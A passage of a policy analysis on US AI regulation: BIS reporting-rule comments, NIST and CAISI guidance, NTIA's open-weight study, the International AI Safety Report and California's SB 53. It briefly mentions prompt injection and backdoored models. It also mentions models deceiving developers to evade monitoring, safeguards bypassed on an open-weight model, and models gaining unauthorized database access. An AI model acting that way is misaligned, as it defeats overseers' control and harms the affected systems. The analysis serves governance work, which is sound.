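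METR also noted that the draft's binding text required only the results of "relevant" red-team tests. The draft's explanation was more specific, listing the results BIS wanted to see on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. METR wanted this list in the rule itself so that companies could not decide for themselves which dangers were relevant.

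Some comments were about the thresholds. The order had set a lower one, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* showed that the word "primarily" was ambiguous. Suppose 60% of one model's training data is biological and only 40% of another's, but the second model has twice as much data. The second has then learned from a third more biological data than the first, yet it might escape the lower threshold. (BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey, so this comment would have been more useful there.)

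In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) compared the reporting thresholds for clusters and models. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations a second would take less than 12 days to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth as fast would not have to be reported, but could train a reportable model in about 116 days. The company would still have had to report the training run, but BIS would have had no separate record of the hardware to check the report against. Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 operations a second might be a better cluster threshold.

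Commenters who disagreed on many other issues agreed that companies should not send their most sensitive information by ordinary email. METR asked for end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. Two technology trade associations, CCIA (2024) and SIIA (2024), also wanted a safer method than email.

### Requests for narrower duties

Both trade associations mainly wanted to file fewer reports, one or two a year instead of four, and CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. BIS had estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, which is 333 hours each if there are 15 of them. Both associations called this much too low, but neither gave its own estimate. The Center for AI Policy thought the cost was minimal compared with the cost of developing a large model, which seems right for companies of this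 size.

Anthropic also asked for two reports a year and more time to answer, according to Bullock. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information and to limit what it used the answers for. Neither objected to mandatory reporting as such. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, did object, arguing that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law and that BIS should not use it in peacetime for purposes not directly linked to defense production. Bullock replied that the act defines national defense broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties had used it that way for decades.

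Besides the burden, industry comments addressed the quality of BIS's questions. SIIA warned that the benchmarks BIS was likely to ask about were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change, and that BIS would have to keep refining its questions about dangerous abilities as the science improved. It wanted BIS to consult companies each time. This would keep the questions current, but it would also give companies a regular chance to weaken the questions they have to answer.

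### Dangers and blind spots

METR suggested that BIS ask how good models were at AI research. The draft mentioned models that copy themselves but not models that speed up the development of other models. METR proposed collecting scores on a machine learning engineering benchmark and having companies survey their staff on how much they expected progress to accelerate over the next year.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Omaar (2024) asked BIS to replace the computing thresholds with performance thresholds, which would also cover capable models that need little computing. But a company could not apply performance thresholds before training a model, and the rule was meant to give the government up to six months' warning. Encode Justice accepted computing thresholds as a stopgap and asked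 BIS to revise them twice a year.

Other commenters worried about what companies might leave out of their reports. Chaudhry wanted BIS to see raw test results as well as averages. In his example, 100 biologists test a model that makes them 10% better on average at working toward a biological weapon, but ten of them improve by 20%. Those ten matter most, and BIS would not see them if it received only the average. He also wanted to know who the testers were and whether they had a financial interest in the result.

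Chaudhry and the nonprofit Palisade Research both asked for a channel for employees to tell BIS that their company's report was wrong. Palisade Research also wanted BIS to interview employees every quarter. An employee channel is probably the best protection proposed in these comments against a company that hides a known danger, because all the other information in the system would come from the company.

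### Unforeseen behavior within a week

Chaudhry proposed that companies disclose "unforeseen system behaviors" within one week of discovering them, to cover dangers that appear between reports. Suppose a company sends its notification on April 15, answers BIS's questions by mid-May, and discovers on May 20 that its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Its next notification is due on July 15, and even if BIS sends new questions that day, the company has until August 14 to answer them, almost three months after the discovery. Under Chaudhry's proposal, it would have to disclose the discovery by May 27.

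He defined them as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably have expected from the activities the company had planned for the next six months. ("Dual-use" here means that a model could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.) The duty to report depends on whether the capability was unexpected, not on a list of known dangers, so it could cover something that no legislator, official or commenter had imagined.

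But whether an ability is "unforeseen" depends on what the company expected, which only the company knows. A company could avoid reporting an ability by saying it had expected it. The week for reporting also starts at discovery, so a company that tested its models less would have less to disclose.

Palisade Research made a similar proposal with a different trigger. Companies would have had five days to report any major improvement in capabilities with imminent implications for national defense, whether or not they had expected it. Palisade also wanted companies to forecast when they or others would develop particular dangerous abilities. This would have fixed much of the problem with Chaudhry's definition, because BIS could have checked a company's claim that it was not surprised against its forecasts.

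Encode Justice preferred to let BIS ask questions outside the normal schedule, in the two weeks before or after a large training run and in the two weeks before a release. It cited press reports that one developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a model. This would spare the company from deciding what counts as surprising, but BIS would need to know when to ask.

BIS could probably have adopted a one-week deadline without proposing the rule again. It had asked for comments on the reporting schedule and on "alternatives for achieving timely reporting", so a court would likely have accepted the change as a logical outgrowth of the proposal. Chaudhry's plan for a national registry of advanced chips would have been harder to add, and he acknowledged that some of his related ideas for controlling hardware might fall outside the powers the order gave BIS.

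### What became of the rule

Bullock expected BIS to finish some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 within days of taking office in January 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025). Part of the rule's legal basis remained, because the Defense Production Act was still in force and an older executive order had given the Commerce Department the power to use it. But BIS no longer had any instruction to finish the rule.

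Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the rule still on the department's spring 2025 list of planned regulations, at the final rule stage, though perhaps only because nobody had removed it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, an incomplete summary of the 2026 list, does not include it among either the planned or the withdrawn rules. The rule has probably stalled without a formal withdrawal.

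Reviving it might now require Congress to act. Most powers under the Defense Production Act were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which describes a House bill to extend them by five years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate bill from June, would require certain developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. Such a law would give the department a firmer basis than a new use of the Defense Production Act.

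Without a final rule, BIS never had to answer the comments, and it left even the METR correction unanswered.

In January 2025, a week before the change of administration, BIS published another rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, as an interim final rule. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, though, the rule was still legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the Government Accountability Office had decided that the announcement counted as a rule for the purposes of congressional review. An agency has to take formal steps to drop a finished rule, but not to drop a proposed one. Asking for comments first produces a better rule, but the agency risks running out of time to finish it before an election.

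### Guidelines on misuse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, was writing voluntary guidelines for many of the same companies. In July 2024 its AI Safety Institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It advised developers on predicting how people might misuse a model, measuring the risk, protecting the model from theft, and watching for misuse after release. Omaar thought the draft was a better starting point than the BIS rule because NIST judged models by their capabilities rather than by the computing used to train them.

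NIST took comments until September and published a second draft in January 2025. The new draft had more detailed advice on testing models and new appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It included advice for other companies in the supply chain as well as the original developer. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do without it, and covered open models in more detail.

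NIST credited public feedback for the revision, but it had no duty to answer each comment, so specific changes are hard to trace to specific commenters. The emphasis on marginal risk, for example, could have come from commenters who defended open models or from inside the department, whose July 2024 study of open-weight models had used the same test.

President Trump repealed the order behind the guidelines days after the second draft came out. The guidelines still drew comments, including one from the Center for AI Policy that proposed five changes, but they remained a draft a year later.

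### A request about AI agents

In 2025 the department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026 CAISI published a request for information on the security of AI agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions such as running code or sending messages. CAISI asked which threats are particular to agents, how developers could defend against them, how to measure an agent's security, and how to limit and monitor what an agent can access. Comments were due on March 9.

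CAISI already named several dangers in its request. One was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Another was a model with a back door that someone planted during training. CAISI also asked about models that nobody had tampered with but that might still cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal. The state laws on frontier models cover that last danger only where it could end in catastrophe, so CAISI could ask about it much more broadly.

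In February, about three weeks before the comments were due, CAISI announced a program to develop standards for AI agents. The comments may have shaped the program's later work, but they cannot have been the reason for starting it. A request for information also contains no draft to compare with a later version, so the influence of any one comment is even harder to see than with AI 800-1.

### Is guidance really quicker?

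NIST took about six months to revise AI 800-1. BIS published its first proposal more than ten months after the executive order and never published a second version. So guidance was quicker to revise, but it was just as vulnerable to a change of government, because the new administration revoked the order behind both documents. Companies could also have ignored the NIST guidelines even if the agency had finished them.

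BIS has since shown that it can act on a frontier model quickly and with legal force when it leaves out the public. On June 12, 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a regulation that lets BIS notify a particular company that it needs a license. Anthropic took both models offline, and the department fully reversed its decision within weeks, as reported in ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). A letter to one company can deal with an emergency, but it doesn't set requirements for other developers.

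In its comment, METR asked for the BIS rule to require red-team results "based on relevant guidance from NIST AI 800-1". BIS would have made the reports mandatory, and NIST could have updated the testing advice quickly, without waiting for BIS to amend the rule. But companies would then have had a reason to fight over the guidance as hard as they fight over rules, which might have slowed NIST somewhat.

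## Two commissioned studies: open-weight models and the International AI Safety Report

Executive Order 14110, which led to the BIS reporting rule and the NIST guidelines, also ordered a study of open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. The White House gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. The report had to cover the risks of people retraining these models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for research, and possible ways to manage both. The department also had to consult the State Department and any other agencies the commerce secretary chose.

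The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, conducted the study. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on July 30, four days after the deadline, a shorter delay than in the EPA's air quality reviews.

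### How NTIA measured the danger

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can block a user, watch for misuse and repair a faulty safeguard. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, run it on their own computers and share copies that the developer cannot recall.

NTIA counted only the marginal risk of open weights, and a risk had to meet three conditions to qualify:

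1. It is greater for open-weight models than for similar models with private weights.
2. It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models and for other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

If an open-weight model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but a search engine finds the same instructions just as easily, the model's marginal risk is zero. Commenters generally agreed with assessing marginal risk, which avoids singling out open models for dangers that would exist without them.

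The third condition makes sense for a decision about restricting releases, but showing that a risk meets it is very hard. Researchers mostly test models that are already out, and NTIA acknowledged that proof of a danger might come only after the model's release. Under this condition, each release also raises the baseline for judging the next one. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none of them adds much marginal risk, though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first.

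NTIA found little in 2024 that met the test. It concluded that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. The effect on cyberattacks was unclear, though NTIA thought help with phishing might be the biggest near-term risk. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that evades human control, but NTIA said in a footnote that AI agents were at too early a stage for it to discuss this in depth.

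The order also limited the study to models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters (roughly, the number of weights), and NTIA used 10 billion as the cutoff. But people were already using smaller models to make sexual images of children, and some tools for designing proteins or DNA had only hundreds of millions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out after the order and has about 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA pointed all this out and discussed some of the smaller models, although the order's definition allowed it to leave them out.

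### Why it recommended monitoring

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and leaving open models alone or promoting them. It chose monitoring because it had too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

Restrictions would also have had drawbacks. Safety researchers outside the big companies need access to weights, and investment might have moved to countries with looser rules. A ban would have reduced the evidence for deciding whether a ban was needed, and it would have done little about models from countries that allowed their release. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Doing nothing would have taken fewer resources, but it would have left the government less able to notice or respond to a new danger.

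In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for "an ongoing program" to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if necessary. The program would have tracked what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. A restriction works best if it comes before an open-weight model catches up. Tests of the best closed models would give early warning of what open-weight models could soon do.

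An appendix shows how a threshold might work for weapons. Officials would ask how much training someone needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to get the materials:

- If it takes a specialized doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, they do nothing.
- If a hobbyist could do it with the same materials, they consider restricting the model.
- If it takes a specialized master's degree but the law does not restrict the materials, they consider restricting either the model or the materials.

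NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration. Still, it suits a changing technology better than a computing threshold does, because it measures what people can do with a model. Officials would have to think of a risk before they could draw a grid for it, and NTIA wanted them to include unlikely risks.

NTIA did not examine in detail whether any agency had the legal power to impose the restrictions. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, so its main recommendation depended on abilities the government still had to build.

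### After the order's repeal

President Trump revoked the order less than six months after the study came out. A later White House order required officials to identify actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. NTIA had only given advice, so there was no rule to rescind. It is unclear whether anyone set up the program.

The government now does some of this work by testing models itself. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In September, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3,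 from the Chinese company Zhipu, and found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

Defense One (2026) reported that a presidential order in June 2026 also provided for classified benchmarks to inform a voluntary framework for AI developers. These efforts all produce the kind of evidence NTIA wanted. But the assessment of GLM-5.3 came after its release, when restricting the weights could no longer do much, and a Chinese developer has little reason to join a voluntary American framework.

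### Open-weight models in late 2026

In 2024 NTIA expected open models to match closed ones "within months or years". For cyberattacks, it took months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected users because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the open model GLM-5.3 had a similar ability five months later. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

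Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest openly available model it had tested. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though it was still behind the leading models.

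In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, gives a slightly longer estimate. Seven months is still less than the nine NTIA had for its study, and BIS took more than ten just to propose its reporting rule. An agency that waited for an ability to appear in a closed model before starting to write a rule would probably finish too late.

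NTIA's suggestion that AI might only continue existing trends in hacking also looks dated. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that used a model from DeepSeek. (Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, as both NTIA and Fasano and colleagues point out.)

Many of the leading open-weight developers are now Chinese. NTIA's 2024 examples were mostly American, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, and Washington could have stopped them from publishing weights, but it cannot stop Zhipu or Moonshot. It could try to stop Americans from using the Chinese models, and *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument over doing so. But the House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese models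 widely and that much of this use is "hard to track", since anyone can download, adapt and rename a model. NTIA had suggested measuring how widely people adopt a system, which would have been useful here.

The advice not to restrict open models was reasonable given the evidence in 2024. But it made sense only if the government also followed the advice to keep monitoring them, and nothing required it to do both.

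### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, commissioned a broader study, the *International AI Safety Report*. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are emerging, and how well people can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

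More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The European Union, the United Nations, the OECD and 29 countries each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Australia's member was Liming Zhu of the national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). The panel advises Bengio on the content, but the writers have full discretion over it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only". A government can therefore dispute a finding that embarrasses its companies but cannot remove it, whereas the White House can hold back an agency's draft rule.

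The International AI Safety Report does not recommend specific policies. It can report that a safeguard often fails, for example, but not that a law should require a better one. This probably helps countries that disagree about regulation agree on the facts. It also leaves legislators with more to decide than NTIA left the president, since NTIA recommended one of three policies to him.

The report's breadth makes it useful for finding what a fixed list has missed. It covers deepfakes and the job market, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The American state laws on frontier models list neither as a catastrophic risk. A legislator could compare the report with these laws and ask whether each omission was deliberate.

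### Why one report a year was too few

In October 2025 the team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. Its leaders explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were new when the first edition came out, and nobody was sure what they would lead to. Nine months later, millions of people were using them every day.

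The first update, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered new abilities and their effects on risk. Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works, summarizes the changes since January 2025. New training methods had produced systems that could reason step by step and work for longer without help, which created new challenges in three areas:

- **Biological risks.** A model that can reason through a long procedure could plausibly help a novice with more of the steps in making a weapon.
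- **Cybersecurity.** An attack on a network takes many steps, so a model that works for longer on its own can complete more of it.
- **Oversight of AI systems.** A person who checks a model's work only at the end has fewer chances to notice a mistake or a harmful action.

These changes involved dangers that California, New York and Illinois already list in their laws (biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control), so legislators would not have needed to add a category. But a developer that had tested its models for these dangers in early 2025 would have had good reason to test again. The second update, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management, which is relevant to any law that names a particular safeguard.

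Even with the updates, the evidence goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about seven months before an open-weight model had similar abilities. Researchers need time to study a model and publish their results before anyone can summarize them, so more frequent updates can remove only part of the delay.

### From a report to a requirement

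Governments nominate people to the panel but don't have to respond to what the experts write. The official announcement of the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said the findings would inform discussions at a summit in India later that month, which is still far from making a binding rule. Legislators and officials can also use the report when they draft laws, but because it contains no proposed wording, its influence on those laws is hard to detect.

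An American agency could use the report to find relevant research, but OSHA's defeat over its 1989 limits suggests that the agency should not simply adopt the report's conclusions. To require a new test for biological risks, it would need to show why the test was suitable, using the underlying studies as well as the report's summary of them.

It also matters who commissions a study. California's expert report led to a law within a few months. It helped that the governor who had ordered the report could sign the bill. NTIA did its study for a president who left office before the government had built the monitoring program. The *International AI Safety Report* has dozens of sponsors, so it depends less on any one election, but none of them is responsible for acting on it.

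A legislature could fix part of this by requiring its AI regulator to explain in writing which findings in each new edition call for a change in the rules. The regulator would gain no new powers and could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to give its reasons. The legislature would also learn when the regulator lacked the power to make a change.

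## California: a commissioned report and a yearly review

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill and commissioned the report behind the new law. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update part of the law, but the final version leaves every change to the legislature.

### From the veto to SB 53

The vetoed bill, SB 1047 by Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. A new Board of Frontier Models could have changed the bill's scope by issuing regulations.

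Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints in part, he asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The last point was an odd complaint, because the bill he vetoed had a board to update its scope. SB 53 has no updating mechanism as strong.

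He then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. They argued for "trust but verify", an approach in which developers choose their own safety practices but disclose them so that others can check. One of the cautionary examples they cited was the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

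SB 53 had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, within weeks of the report, Wiener added transparency duties for the largest developers. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group's recommendations.

### What legislators kept and dropped

The final law follows the report on disclosure and incident reporting, but not on outside checks or on which companies to cover.

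| The working group's advice | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Have developers disclose risks and safeguards | Requires published frameworks and transparency reports |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from users | Does both, but mainly for incidents that have already done serious harm |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Adds this protection, but only for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
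| Have independent evaluators check safety practices | Requires no outside check, though large developers must disclose how far they used one |
| Avoid generic thresholds based on the developer, such as its size | Puts most duties on companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Have a way to update thresholds and to replace the metrics behind them | Asks a state department for yearly advice |

An earlier draft of the bill was closer to the report. It would have required independent audits from 2030, protected contractors who were whistleblowers, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million instead of $1 million. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the changes to technology industry lobbying.

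In July, the committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small startups, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. Three business groups that wanted further changes to the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the threshold. They quoted the working group's warning that small companies can build risky models, as DeepSeek had shown.

The last major amendments are dated September 5, and the committee held its hearing on September 11. Its staff noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. An agency that changed a proposed rule this much would probably have had to ask for comments again, but a legislature doesn't have to.

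### The yearly review

The July draft would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation every year to keep the law's scope up to date, according to the same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The attorney general could not have extended the definition to poorly resourced developers or to those far behind the frontier. If such developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to promptly send the legislature a proposal.

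Legislators later removed this power. Section 22757.14 of the final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), gives the task to the Department of Technology, which also oversees the state's own computer projects. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must review recent evidence and advise the legislature on whether to update three definitions:

- "frontier model", so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development";
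- "frontier developer", so that it covers developers who are themselves at the frontier;
- "large frontier developer", so that it covers frontier developers that are "well-resourced".

The updated definitions should reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". The department must also take into account:

- "similar thresholds used in international standards or federal law, guidance, or regulations";
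- "input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities";
- how far developers can tell "before beginning to train or deploy" a model whether the law will apply to them;
- how hard it is to work out whether the law applies to a given developer or model;
- the "external verifiability" of the answer, so that people outside the company can check it.

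The July draft already contained nearly all of this. One addition requires the department to align its advice with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of SB 53.

The committee thought the department might recommend a definition based on what a model can do. But developers can't measure a model's abilities before training it, so a preference for early, simple and checkable answers favors a computing threshold.

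A bigger problem is the instruction to follow the frontier, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous after better models appear. If the largest training runs keep growing, the department could follow the law exactly and recommend a higher threshold, even though models below the new threshold would be no safer than before. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it neglected smaller models, yet the review in the law he signed mainly concerns models at the frontier.

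The existing threshold is also becoming outdated. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, says algorithmic efficiency usually doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about half as many by the first review, 15 months later. It would take less than a third as many by January 2028, if the legislature changed the law after that review and the change took effect then. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out soon after the signing that DeepSeek's latest models were already below the threshold. Government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models.

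### A harm that is not on the list

The department's duty to make recommendations covers only the three definitions of models and developers, so it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. It could still mention a new danger in its report, because it must look at "recent evidence and developments" in general.

Suppose that in 2027 researchers find that AI models can secretly push large numbers of people toward self-harm. The department could report on time and recommend a well-chosen new computing threshold without mentioning the finding. Developers could leave the danger out of their frameworks until a legislator noticed the problem and got a bill passed.

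The July draft would not have solved this, because it would have let the attorney general change only which developers the law covered. Losing that rulemaking power therefore matters for updating the computing threshold, but not for addressing a new kind of harm.

Legislators also changed the list of harms between July and September. They widened it by lowering the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, but other changes narrowed it. The July draft included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the final law lists a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a criminal gang plan and run a billion-dollar attack may therefore pose no catastrophic risk under the law, because people stay in charge throughout. The draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law requires a single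 incident. Legislators chose this wording under time pressure, which is a good reason to review it, but the yearly review doesn't include it.

### What the state will learn from companies

SB 53 also creates three sources of evidence that are exempt from California's public records law: incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of risks from models that companies use internally.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office may choose not to read their reports. The law defines four kinds of critical incident:

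- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

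The July draft would have covered any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt, and a loss of control that damaged only property. The final law leaves out most near misses, which are often the best warning of a new danger.

Whistleblowers can report to the attorney general. SB 53's new protection covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" or that the company has broken the law. Employees at a frontier developer can also report dangers from models below the computing threshold, which the incident reports don't cover. But the protection excludes contractors, including outside testers, who may be the first to find a problem. An engineer in another department is protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.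 Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could give the earliest warning, since companies may use a model for months before they release it. Under the July draft, developers would have had to publish the assessments.

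From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor a yearly report on incidents, and the attorney general must send them one on whistleblower reports. Both will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. This may show that incidents are becoming more common, but it could easily obscure a single unusual incident, the kind most likely to reveal a gap in the law.

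The two offices may pass individual incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Those agencies could include the Department of Technology, but nobody has to send the department anything. The law has no similar provision for passing on the internal summaries, and neither yearly report includes them. So the department could write its review without seeing the state's best evidence.

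All three sources also depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Companies assess and report the dangers listed in the definition, so the state will learn more about those and may hear nothing about a danger the definition omits.

### Who should decide?

There is a good case for leaving the decision with legislators. The definitions determine which companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and voters can remove the legislators who write them. Under the July draft, the attorney general would have decided whom the law covered, received the incident reports and brought the lawsuits, which is a lot of power for one office. Legislators can also change any part of the law, including the list of harms. And they don't have to support each number with evidence that would satisfy a court, as OSHA did; it lost its 1989 exposure limits because it lacked that evidence.

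California's legislature passed SB 53 only about three months after the working group reported. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law for having no good way to update it. But the group also notes that active state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, so this weakness would matter more if Congress copied the law.

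Part of SB 53 can also adapt without a new bill, because large developers update their own frameworks. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The argument against the yearly review is that the legislature can ignore the department's advice without a hearing, a vote or an explanation. Even a routine change to the computing threshold needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. A bill to lower the threshold would also give companies a chance to weaken other parts of the law, and they did well in the 2025 negotiations.

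It would make more sense to split the job between an agency and the legislature. The agency could adjust the computing threshold within limits set by the legislature, since the threshold is a technical proxy that needs frequent changes. New York has already given an office some power to write rules. Legislators should keep deciding which harms count as catastrophic, because that is a political choice, but they should get advice on it every year, as they do on the threshold, and be required to respond.

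### The first year

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) studied how California should put SB 53 into practice. They see the law as a response to a dilemma. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws need.

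Singer and colleagues found that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now well documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Yet under the law, a company might not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also call for stronger outside evaluation and a response to AI that automates AI research.

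Several basic questions about the law remain open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The report is well informed but not independent. Singer was also a lead author of the 2025 report, and Cuéllar, another author, helped lead the working group and now works at Anthropic. They were therefore unlikely to conclude that the basic approach was wrong.

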